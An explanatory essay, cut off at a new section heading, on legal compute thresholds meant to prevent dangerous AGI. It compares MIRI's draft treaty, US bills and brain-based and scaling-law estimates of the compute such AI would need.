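# Compute thresholds for dangerous AGI, and whether hardware limits could slow research without rolling back narrow AI

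## The question, the units, and the limits that have been proposed

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, set in law, above which a government forbids, pauses or supervises work on artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power used to train, test or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Some thresholds only trigger oversight, such as the one in a 2025 US Senate bill that would have the federal government oversee any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some people want to use thresholds to keep anyone from building dangerously capable AI, or to delay it until researchers know how to make it safe.

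Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted one of the most detailed plans for preventing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence for treaty purposes as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to stop well short of that point, before anyone has an AGI that can do AI research by itself, because they expect such a system to speed up later AI development.

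A hardware limit is any rule that restricts AI by restricting chips or their use. Such limits appeal to people who want to stop AI because chips are physical objects, while an algorithm can be sent by email. Developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain.

The case for such a limit rests on three claims:

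- Dangerous AI needs far more compute than ordinary use does. Otherwise a line low enough to stop it would also fall on office computers and hospital servers.
- A limit slows frontier research in particular. Researchers who lose their large machines must not be able to make up the loss with cleverer methods on small ones.
- Narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms, can carry on.

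Each claim can be false even if the others are true. A limit could leave every AI system that reads mammograms untouched and still not delay dangerous AGI, or it could delay dangerous AGI by decades but also prevent a good deal of useful science.

### FLOP, chips, and what people spend them on

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People measure a training run by its total FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion additions and multiplications. FLOP per second measures speed. A limit in FLOP restricts the total arithmetic that goes into a model, however long it takes, while a limit on chips restricts how fast somebody could do it.

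Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts or acts well on its training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, consistent with Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

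Inference means running a model after training, and it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes some 7 × 10^13 operations, roughly one forty-billionth of what its training took. A popular service produces so many answers that its total inference compute can rival or exceed its training compute, but no single user needs anything like a training run's worth of compute at once.

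Developers also use compute for post-training and experiments. Post-training is further training of a finished base model, for instance by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Experiment compute is used to try out ideas before and between the big runs. An ordinary cap on the size of a single run restricts an experiment only if that experiment is itself large, although Scher and colleagues define "training run" broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and large searches over training settings. They exclude anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as prompting, so their draft sets no FLOP ceiling on inference. This is a gap because developers have learned to get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. They cite OpenAI's o-series of models as an early sign of this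 shift.

Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each value. With 8 bits the H100 works twice as fast but less precisely, a trade developers increasingly accept. To measure a training run, the draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent of its operations or the raw number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore makes a developer reach the cap sooner, without allowing more operations under it.

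### Four places to put a limit

A training cap bans training runs above a stated number of FLOP. It targets what people fear, a new and more capable general model, more directly than any other hardware limit, and it leaves the chips free for other work. But it is hard to enforce, because enforcement requires knowing what the chips are doing, and a training run isn't visible from outside.

For that reason the planners pair it with a cluster limit, which caps how many chips anyone may link without registration and monitoring. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on a job together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed this limit. Countries would have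 120 days to find all such clusters and gather them in declared facilities. Owners would keep their hardware, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

Limits on chip production act earlier in the supply chain, by restricting the number of chips in the world. The authors considered an extreme version, in which countries decommission both existing AI chips and the factories and suppliers behind them. The advantage is that a government that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one with data centres full of idle or monitored chips could move quickly towards superintelligence. They decided against it to keep today's AI in use, and settled for tracking new chips as they leave the factory and for export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

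The remaining option is to change the chip's design so that it can run finished models but not train new ones, or so that it reports its own use. In principle, such chips would not have to be kept in declared buildings. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, which the MIRI draft relies on for this point, estimated that developing mechanisms that could withstand a covertly hostile state would take two to five years.

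### The proposals and their numbers

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems above a computing threshold agreed by the parties. The same year, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for hard limits on the compute used both to train neural networks and to run them. These proposals are mainly of historical interest, though Aguirre's limit on running networks covers a gap that MIRI's later draft leaves open.

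That later draft sets three tiers of training compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train any model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. These runs may use only methods from an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can pause them if the model shows worrying abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

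The third threshold, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training and exists because of the models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the parameters for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them while letting people otherwise keep using them. The technical body could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing.

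An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same FLOP thresholds but a gentler procedure. It was published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An international agency would have had 30 days to object to a monitored run, and the run could have proceeded if it did not. According to a footnote, the 16-chip threshold is double what the book had called clearly safe. The people who proposed these thresholds describe them as best guesses.

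Plan A of *AI 2040* raises its ceiling from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, a millionfold increase. A rising ceiling controls the pace of development. Even in its first year, the plan would permit runs a hundred times larger than the largest MIRI would allow.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which combines a compute threshold with a ban based on capabilities. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a figure that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public, until the secretary's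 new department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, regardless of how much compute it used.

Two accounts of that permanent ban differ on whether it covers systems that only match human performance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That wording would ban AGI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a narrower ban on systems that exceed human ability, and adds that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both accounts also include a second test, whether the system could plan the disempowerment of humanity. The summary contains no compute figure.

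"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The pause would indeed leave models already on the market available, but those above the threshold would have to stay as they are. MIRI's draft is ten times stricter about new models but more lenient about changes to existing ones, since it allows post-training up to 10^23 FLOP.

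Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed a less targeted bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which has no FLOP threshold. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. The moratorium would cover any site whose owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or wiring for at least 20 kilowatts per server rack, which are features of a building meant for AI chips.

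The moratorium would end only after Congress had both expressly lifted it and passed laws on many subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, job losses, electricity bills, the climate and union labour. The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of them. That many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under a day and one of 10^26 in about twelve weeks. The bill would not prevent either run in a data centre that had already been built. It freezes the stock of hardware but does not regulate how people use it, and it would restrict new capacity for answering customers' questions or reading scans as much as new capacity for training.

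| Proposal | What it limits | Where the line falls | What happens past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty (2023) | Training | A worldwide ceiling that the parties agree on | Ban |
| Aguirre's limits (2023) | Training and running neural networks | A hard ceiling on the compute for each | Ban |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Training, post-training, clusters | 10^22 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training; 10^24 for all training; 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring from 10^22; bans above 10^23 and 10^24; registration and monitoring of larger clusters |
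| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Training | About 10^26 FLOP, rising to 10^32 by 2035 | Ban on runs above the ceiling of the day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026), as The Standard reports it | Training, modifying and releasing advanced systems | 10^25 operations, with yearly adjustment | Pause until a new department has staff and rules; separate permanent ban on superintelligence |
| U.S. Senate bill for a data-centre moratorium (2026) | Building and upgrading AI data centres; exports of hardware for them | No FLOP figure; AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | No construction until Congress passes new laws |

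### Sixteen chips for two years

Under MIRI's proposed limits, anyone may own 16 H100s without telling the authorities. This cluster limit is linked to MIRI's training cap by how long someone with 16 H100s would need to exceed the cap.

One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 9.9 × 10^14, and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.98 × 10^15. Those are peak speeds. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Scher and colleagues assume that they reach half of the peak, which they call realistic but optimistic. So:

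- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

In 16-bit arithmetic, the same run takes four years. In 8-bit arithmetic but at only 40 per cent of peak speed, it takes two and a half years. Time grows in proportion to the size of the run, so the times for the other thresholds scale accordingly. The table below also gives the number of H100s that would finish each run in 100 days under the same assumptions.

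| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7.3 days | 1 or 2 |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 12 |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 117 |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 1,170 |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 11,700 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 58,500 |

Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take a thousand years on an unregistered cluster in 8-bit arithmetic, and two thousand in 16-bit. No plausible error in the assumptions about precision or chip utilisation would make such a run feasible on that cluster.

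The margin is much thinner nearer to the caps. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls two years unprecedentedly long for a training run and says that the authorities might notice. But such a run is possible, and 117 chips could finish it in little over three months. The cluster limit is weakest against post-training. Sixteen chips reach the legal limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the cluster limit would not stop a person from downloading a powerful model and illegally modifying it past that point over one summer, on hardware that nobody has a duty to register.

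A lower cluster limit would help, and the drafters mention eight chips as a possible revision. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. For now, price is a partial barrier, as 16 H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025 and few private people own that many.

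### Why the thresholds count operations

A government worried about what AI can do would rather regulate capabilities directly, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does in its permanent prohibition. MIRI would also prefer this but doesn't rely on it, because nobody can tell what a model is capable of until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers know how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and inspectors can check the figure from the chips. Compute also tracks cost. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so nobody would do one by accident.

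The MIRI drafters cite an arms control precedent for numerical caps, the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. FLOP are a somewhat weaker measure of danger than kilotons, which measure the explosion itself, because the same amount of computation can go into a translation program, a weather model or a dangerous AI system.

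In her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds on the grounds that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. She wrote that regulators who rely on a threshold overestimate anyone's ability to predict which capabilities appear at which scale. MIRI cites her and concedes most of the particulars. Models trained on better data with better algorithms often perform better despite using fewer operations. Researchers understand fairly well how compute improves a model in the first, large phase of training, but they understand its effect in post-training and at inference much less well. They also have not settled how to count FLOP in every case.

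MIRI replies that compute becomes a better proxy once the other ingredients stop changing. Training compute correlates reasonably well with capability among models that share the same methods and data. The draft agreement would keep methods nearly fixed through a ban on research into more capable general AI and the approved list for monitored runs. This is a fair answer only if the regime actually controls research. Without that control, a fixed threshold would allow more capable models over time. The drafters use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two after the next. The Sanders and Casar bill could respond only through its yearly adjustment, and the secretary would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^24 in the first year to maintain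 the same limit on capability.

Hooker's objection also matters more for some uses of a threshold than for others. A threshold that decides which models undergo safety tests has to separate risky models from harmless ones, and a loose proxy does this badly. A threshold meant to halt development can cover many harmless models, as long as all the dangerous ones are above it. MIRI openly accepts that harmless models would be caught. But a dangerous model from a small training run would defeat the whole plan, and better FLOP accounting would not rule that out.

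The willingness to catch harmless models invites the objection that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP is too low. It is well below the 2025 frontier and even further below that of 2026. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI itself does not consider the frontier models of its time dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap at 10^24 would therefore forbid universities and mid-sized companies from repeating, for a million dollars, what dozens of developers had already done without catastrophe. MIRI acknowledges that setting a threshold too low sacrifices a huge amount of value.

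One argument for the cap is that it would not take effect immediately. The drafters assumed one to two years would pass between writing the agreement and its entry into force. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then do what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 in 2025, which is the range of the two models just named. MIRI adds that the trend is faster in more recent data. By this reasoning, the cap was closer to the frontier than it looked, but since the draft dates from 2025, much of the one to two years has already passed.

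The rest of MIRI's defence is an argument for caution. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and MIRI argues that a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog should brake. Scaling laws, the best forecasting tool available, do not provide this number. They relate training FLOP to cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a company can forecast the loss of a large run from several small ones. But no one can reliably convert loss into the ability to do AI research or design a weapon, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

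If one accepts the premise about the cliff, this is a good argument for slowing down, but a weak one for 10^24 in particular, because the same uncertainty would justify 10^23 or 5 × 10^24. The choice of number depends more on practical considerations. The monitoring threshold should not go below about 10^22, so that hobbyists don't break the law by mistake, and the ban should start slightly below the compute used to train models that people have already lived with. MIRI openly describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available before the agreement, is not enough for anyone to train a superintelligence.

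## Theoretical estimates of the computing power dangerous AI would need

Nobody can safely test MIRI's gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence, so researchers have estimated the requirement from the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist, and from the rate at which language models improve with compute. Nearly all of these estimates are for AI that matches human abilities. A system might become dangerous before that point, for instance if it were very good at AI research and poor at everything else, or only well after it. Even a perfect estimate for human-level AI would therefore not be enough to set a treaty's compute limit.

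### The brain's arithmetic

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. His main method counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signal per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

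Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods. He scaled up from parts of the visual system that software can already imitate, but gave the result less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

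By Carlsmith's estimate, one H100 has roughly the raw arithmetic speed of a human brain. MIRI would let anyone own 16 H100s without registering them, which together have roughly the speed of 16 brains. But Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, and that someone had written the right software, which he says may be very hard. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

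Those figures are for running a mind, whereas a training cap limits the compute for producing one. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to treat growing up as a training run:

- 30 years = 9.5 × 10^8 seconds
- 10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds = 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10^24

This figure matches MIRI's training cap, but only by coincidence, since MIRI chose its number on other grounds. The match is also loose, because Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives totals from 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, to 10^26 FLOP, not far below the largest runs of 2025.

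The sum still matters, because a learning method as efficient as the brain's could produce an adult mind within the cap, leaving no safety margin. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none of them could do everything a capable adult can, so present methods are evidently much less efficient than the brain's, or else the sum omits something.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks memory traffic is part of the omission. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, with about as many bytes moved in and out of memory. AI chips do arithmetic 100 to 1,000 times faster than they can move data, so an artificial network trained with the same number of FLOP moves far less data in and out of memory. Cannell expects AGI to take about as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around 10^25 FLOP.

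The sum also leaves out the work done by evolution. A newborn's brain already has a design that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and human engineers would have to find an equivalent. The sum includes one successful run but none of the failed experiments that would come before it.

### From one lifetime to the whole of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify these omissions in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of that year, to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the task with six quantities, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table follows a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

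| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns roughly as efficiently as a person growing up to the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
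| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. She considered her largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better. The effect of a change is clear at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months of experience to judge for a model that runs a company, and that experience uses compute.

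The lifetime anchor is essentially the 30-year sum above, yet its median is 10,000 times higher. Epoch AI's summary gives a starting value of 10^27 FLOP, although 10^15 FLOP per second over 32 years comes to only 10^24. Cotra then raised the value further, reasoning that engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. She also pointed out that if the raw figure were right, a project on the scale of AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game *StarCraft II*, would have had a substantial chance of transforming the world. This is strong evidence against the raw figure for the methods of the time, but it doesn't apply to methods nobody has found yet.

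For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10^45 for this anchor, while Epoch AI gives 10^41. The method is so coarse that this ten-thousandfold difference between two summaries of the same report hardly changes the overall conclusion.

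Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers about twenty years too late. It attributes the error to underestimated algorithmic progress, not to the anchors. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled annually. At that rate, the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP would have fallen to about 1.4 × 10^25 by 2026.

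Astral Codex Ten adds that the strangest anchors did little harm to the forecast because the high and low ones cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only the most plausible anchor would have got almost the same date. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it doesn't help with a threshold, because a government that bases its cap on the average has no protection if the lowest estimate turns out to be right.

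### Text that passes for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, left biology out. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent at that work. They then use a scaling law to calculate how much training would make the two that hard to tell apart. The law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, is:

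L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The last two terms together measure both the gap between the model's text and real text and how much evidence an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a machine wrote it. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence. Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, by a multiple that Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown factor.

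Suppose the model has to write a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens before an expert becomes 90 per cent sure that a model wrote it, and that the expert is 50 times slower than the ideal judge. The ideal judge would then need 112 tokens, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.016 in natural-logarithm units. With Epoch AI's constants, the smallest training run that reaches this gap takes roughly 10^31 FLOP, ten million times MIRI's cap. It would also need about 5 × 10^16 tokens, some 3,500 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

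The result is extremely sensitive to the assumptions. Loss falls so slowly in this law that a text ten times longer, or a judge ten times sharper, raises the compute needed about three-millionfold. In a later version of the model, Epoch AI took the slowdown factor from a poll of its staff, whose answers ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. That range alone changes the result by a factor of more than a billion. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett estimated 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He thought it most likely that the framework would prove useless for forecasting.

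The Direct Approach also yields only a conditional forecast of an upper bound, as Sempere (2023) pointed out in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Imitating people perfectly would be enough for competence, but it isn't necessary. A program can play superb Go, for example, in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. A company could use an upper bound to estimate how much compute would surely be enough, but a government that wants to prevent AGI by capping compute needs a lower bound, which the Direct Approach does not supply.

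### A gaming PC, or a home computer from 1995

The lowest serious estimates start from the same brain data as Carlsmith's. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms to help make brain-like AI safe, revised Carlsmith's figures downwards in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He preferred a range of 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second and allowed one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second.

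Byrnes considers even this generous, because simulating neurons is an inefficient way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop takes far longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that one PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent about three years streamlining the algorithm.

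Memory is the less certain half of Byrnes's estimate. He first thought an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised some 9,000 books. The card has 24 gigabytes, so 100 gigabytes of knowledge would not fit, but Byrnes kept his 75 per cent figure.

Cannell objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. Emulating them on it would take more like 10^17 FLOP per second, and because the card fetches data slowly, one brain-sized model would need about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, seems by a rough calculation to get about ten times more thinking out of each FLOP than the brain does. Even if Cannell is right, a brain-sized model could run on hardware that MIRI would leave unregistered.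 At the speed Byrnes quotes, 100 of these cards amount to about eight H100-equivalents, half of MIRI's threshold.

Yudkowsky has suggested that far less computing power could be enough. He said a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the limit of human ingenuity turned out to be AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim, and he doubted the 286 in particular because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky was also describing the ultimate limits of software, which he thought people might take a hundred or a thousand years to approach, so his remark has little bearing on a treaty meant to last a few decades.

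### Byrnes's argument that limits would miss the danger

A training cap could still work if an AGI could run on a gaming PC, as long as producing the AGI took a data centre. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that producing one would not take a data centre. He regards the human cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm that begins almost blank. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and the same brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. He thinks large language models lack this core and compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

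Byrnes guesses that a system built on that core could be trained on one gaming card, with a thousandth of the computing power developers were using for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a quarter of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins and would take one RTX 4090 about a year at full speed. Byrnes expects developers to use more chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

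Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. Their work would look unimpressive until late. Language models gained their abilities quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little more work. By analogy, Byrnes thinks that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first clearly relevant brain-like system from superintelligence, and that this stage would take two years at most. Researchers who got stuck could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the missing tricks.

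By then, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train such a system. Knowing where every large data centre is and what code it runs would help a government only slightly. Limiting those data centres beforehand would barely delay the discovery either, because the people likely to make it do not use them. Byrnes thinks regulation of small-scale research is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also fears that campaigns against language models help the researchers he worries about by letting them present their alternatives as the safe option.

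If Byrnes is right about the training compute, the rest of his case is hard to refute. But no existing system learns nearly as efficiently as he expects. He concedes that simulations of the cortex remain toys with no modern practical use, after decades of work and billions of dollars. Every general-purpose AI so far has needed industrial-scale investment, and Astral Codex Ten finds that progress since 2020 has come from giant data centres, with no new paradigm by 2026. Defenders of hardware limits conclude that a new method would probably also need large machines at some point between the first idea and a working AGI, and that a limit would delay it at that stage.

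Byrnes considers the objection that someone would already have found a better paradigm if one existed. He answers that simple inventions, such as wheeled suitcases, sometimes arrive late, though he concedes that this is rare for technologies with extreme profit potential. He thinks the strongest argument is that the cortex proves there is a powerful way of learning that nobody yet understands.

The lack of any impressive brain-like system is weak evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis, since he predicts that there would be none until shortly before the end. But it also leaves the hypothesis with almost no successes to support it, and his figure for training compute rests on his reading of neuroscience. A reasonable person could give the hypothesis a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of being right. Either way, a hardware limit would still slow the route through large language models, but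 its value falls in proportion to the chance that Byrnes's route comes first.

### Choosing a threshold under this much uncertainty

Byrnes's estimate of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and Cotra's evolution anchor differ by nearly twenty orders of magnitude. Not knowing where the danger starts is no reason to assume that it is far away, and by MIRI's analogy the right response is to slow down, as a driver would in fog. Cotra's forecast gives this some support. People who dismissed the forecast as too uncertain to act on tended to assume that the truth was less worrying, but its largest error turned out to be that it was too reassuring.

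But the same reasoning, followed strictly, justifies almost any number, as *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* inadvertently shows. The essay looks for a computer that could not possibly run a dangerous AGI, and the only one it identifies with near certainty is the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer whose memory is too small to hold an ordinary adult's vocabulary. It concludes with fair certainty that the ten largest supercomputers could run a superintelligence. These two limits differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion.

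A regulator can choose a cap better by weighing the risk each further cut would remove against the burden it would impose. If the computing power dangerous AI needs is equally likely to fall within any of twenty orders of magnitude, each tenfold cut within that range removes five percentage points of risk. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP affects a handful of rich companies, while lowering it from 10^22 to 10^21 starts to affect hobbyists. If the harm in question is human extinction, a reduction of five percentage points matters enough to justify a low cap.

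Lowering a compute threshold adds no safety once the threshold is too low to enforce. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought that 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours, might be enough for a superintelligence. The commenter concluded that nobody could practically enforce such a limit, so a plan should not depend on it.

Past training runs raise the lower end of the estimates. Epoch AI adjusted its distribution because runs of up to 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Similarly, the dozens of models trained above 10^24 FLOP are evidence that 10^24 is too little with 2025 methods. This evidence supports MIRI's cap better than general uncertainty about the requirement does, because it concerns a specific range of compute. The argument weakens as methods improve, though, and MIRI acknowledges a further gamble, that illicit research after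 the agreement will not bring the requirement below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts.

Another objection is that a lower limit could be more dangerous. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post from May 2026, argues that an AGI that reliably avoids harming others must be more complex than one that doesn't, and so needs more hardware. A limit between the two requirements would permit only the harmful kind. Commenters replied that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost never turn out ethical by luck, whatever hardware it had. The post also acknowledges that more compute makes it more likely that somebody will build an AGI at all, which counts against raising the limit.

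A regulator most needs to know how fast the computing power required for dangerous AI will fall while a limit is in force. Two people could agree that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a brain and still disagree about whether a cap at 10^24 FLOP would delay dangerous AI by two years or fifty. Neuroscience and scaling laws do not show when someone will find a better method or how much compute the search will use.

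## How far frontier training now stands above ordinary computing

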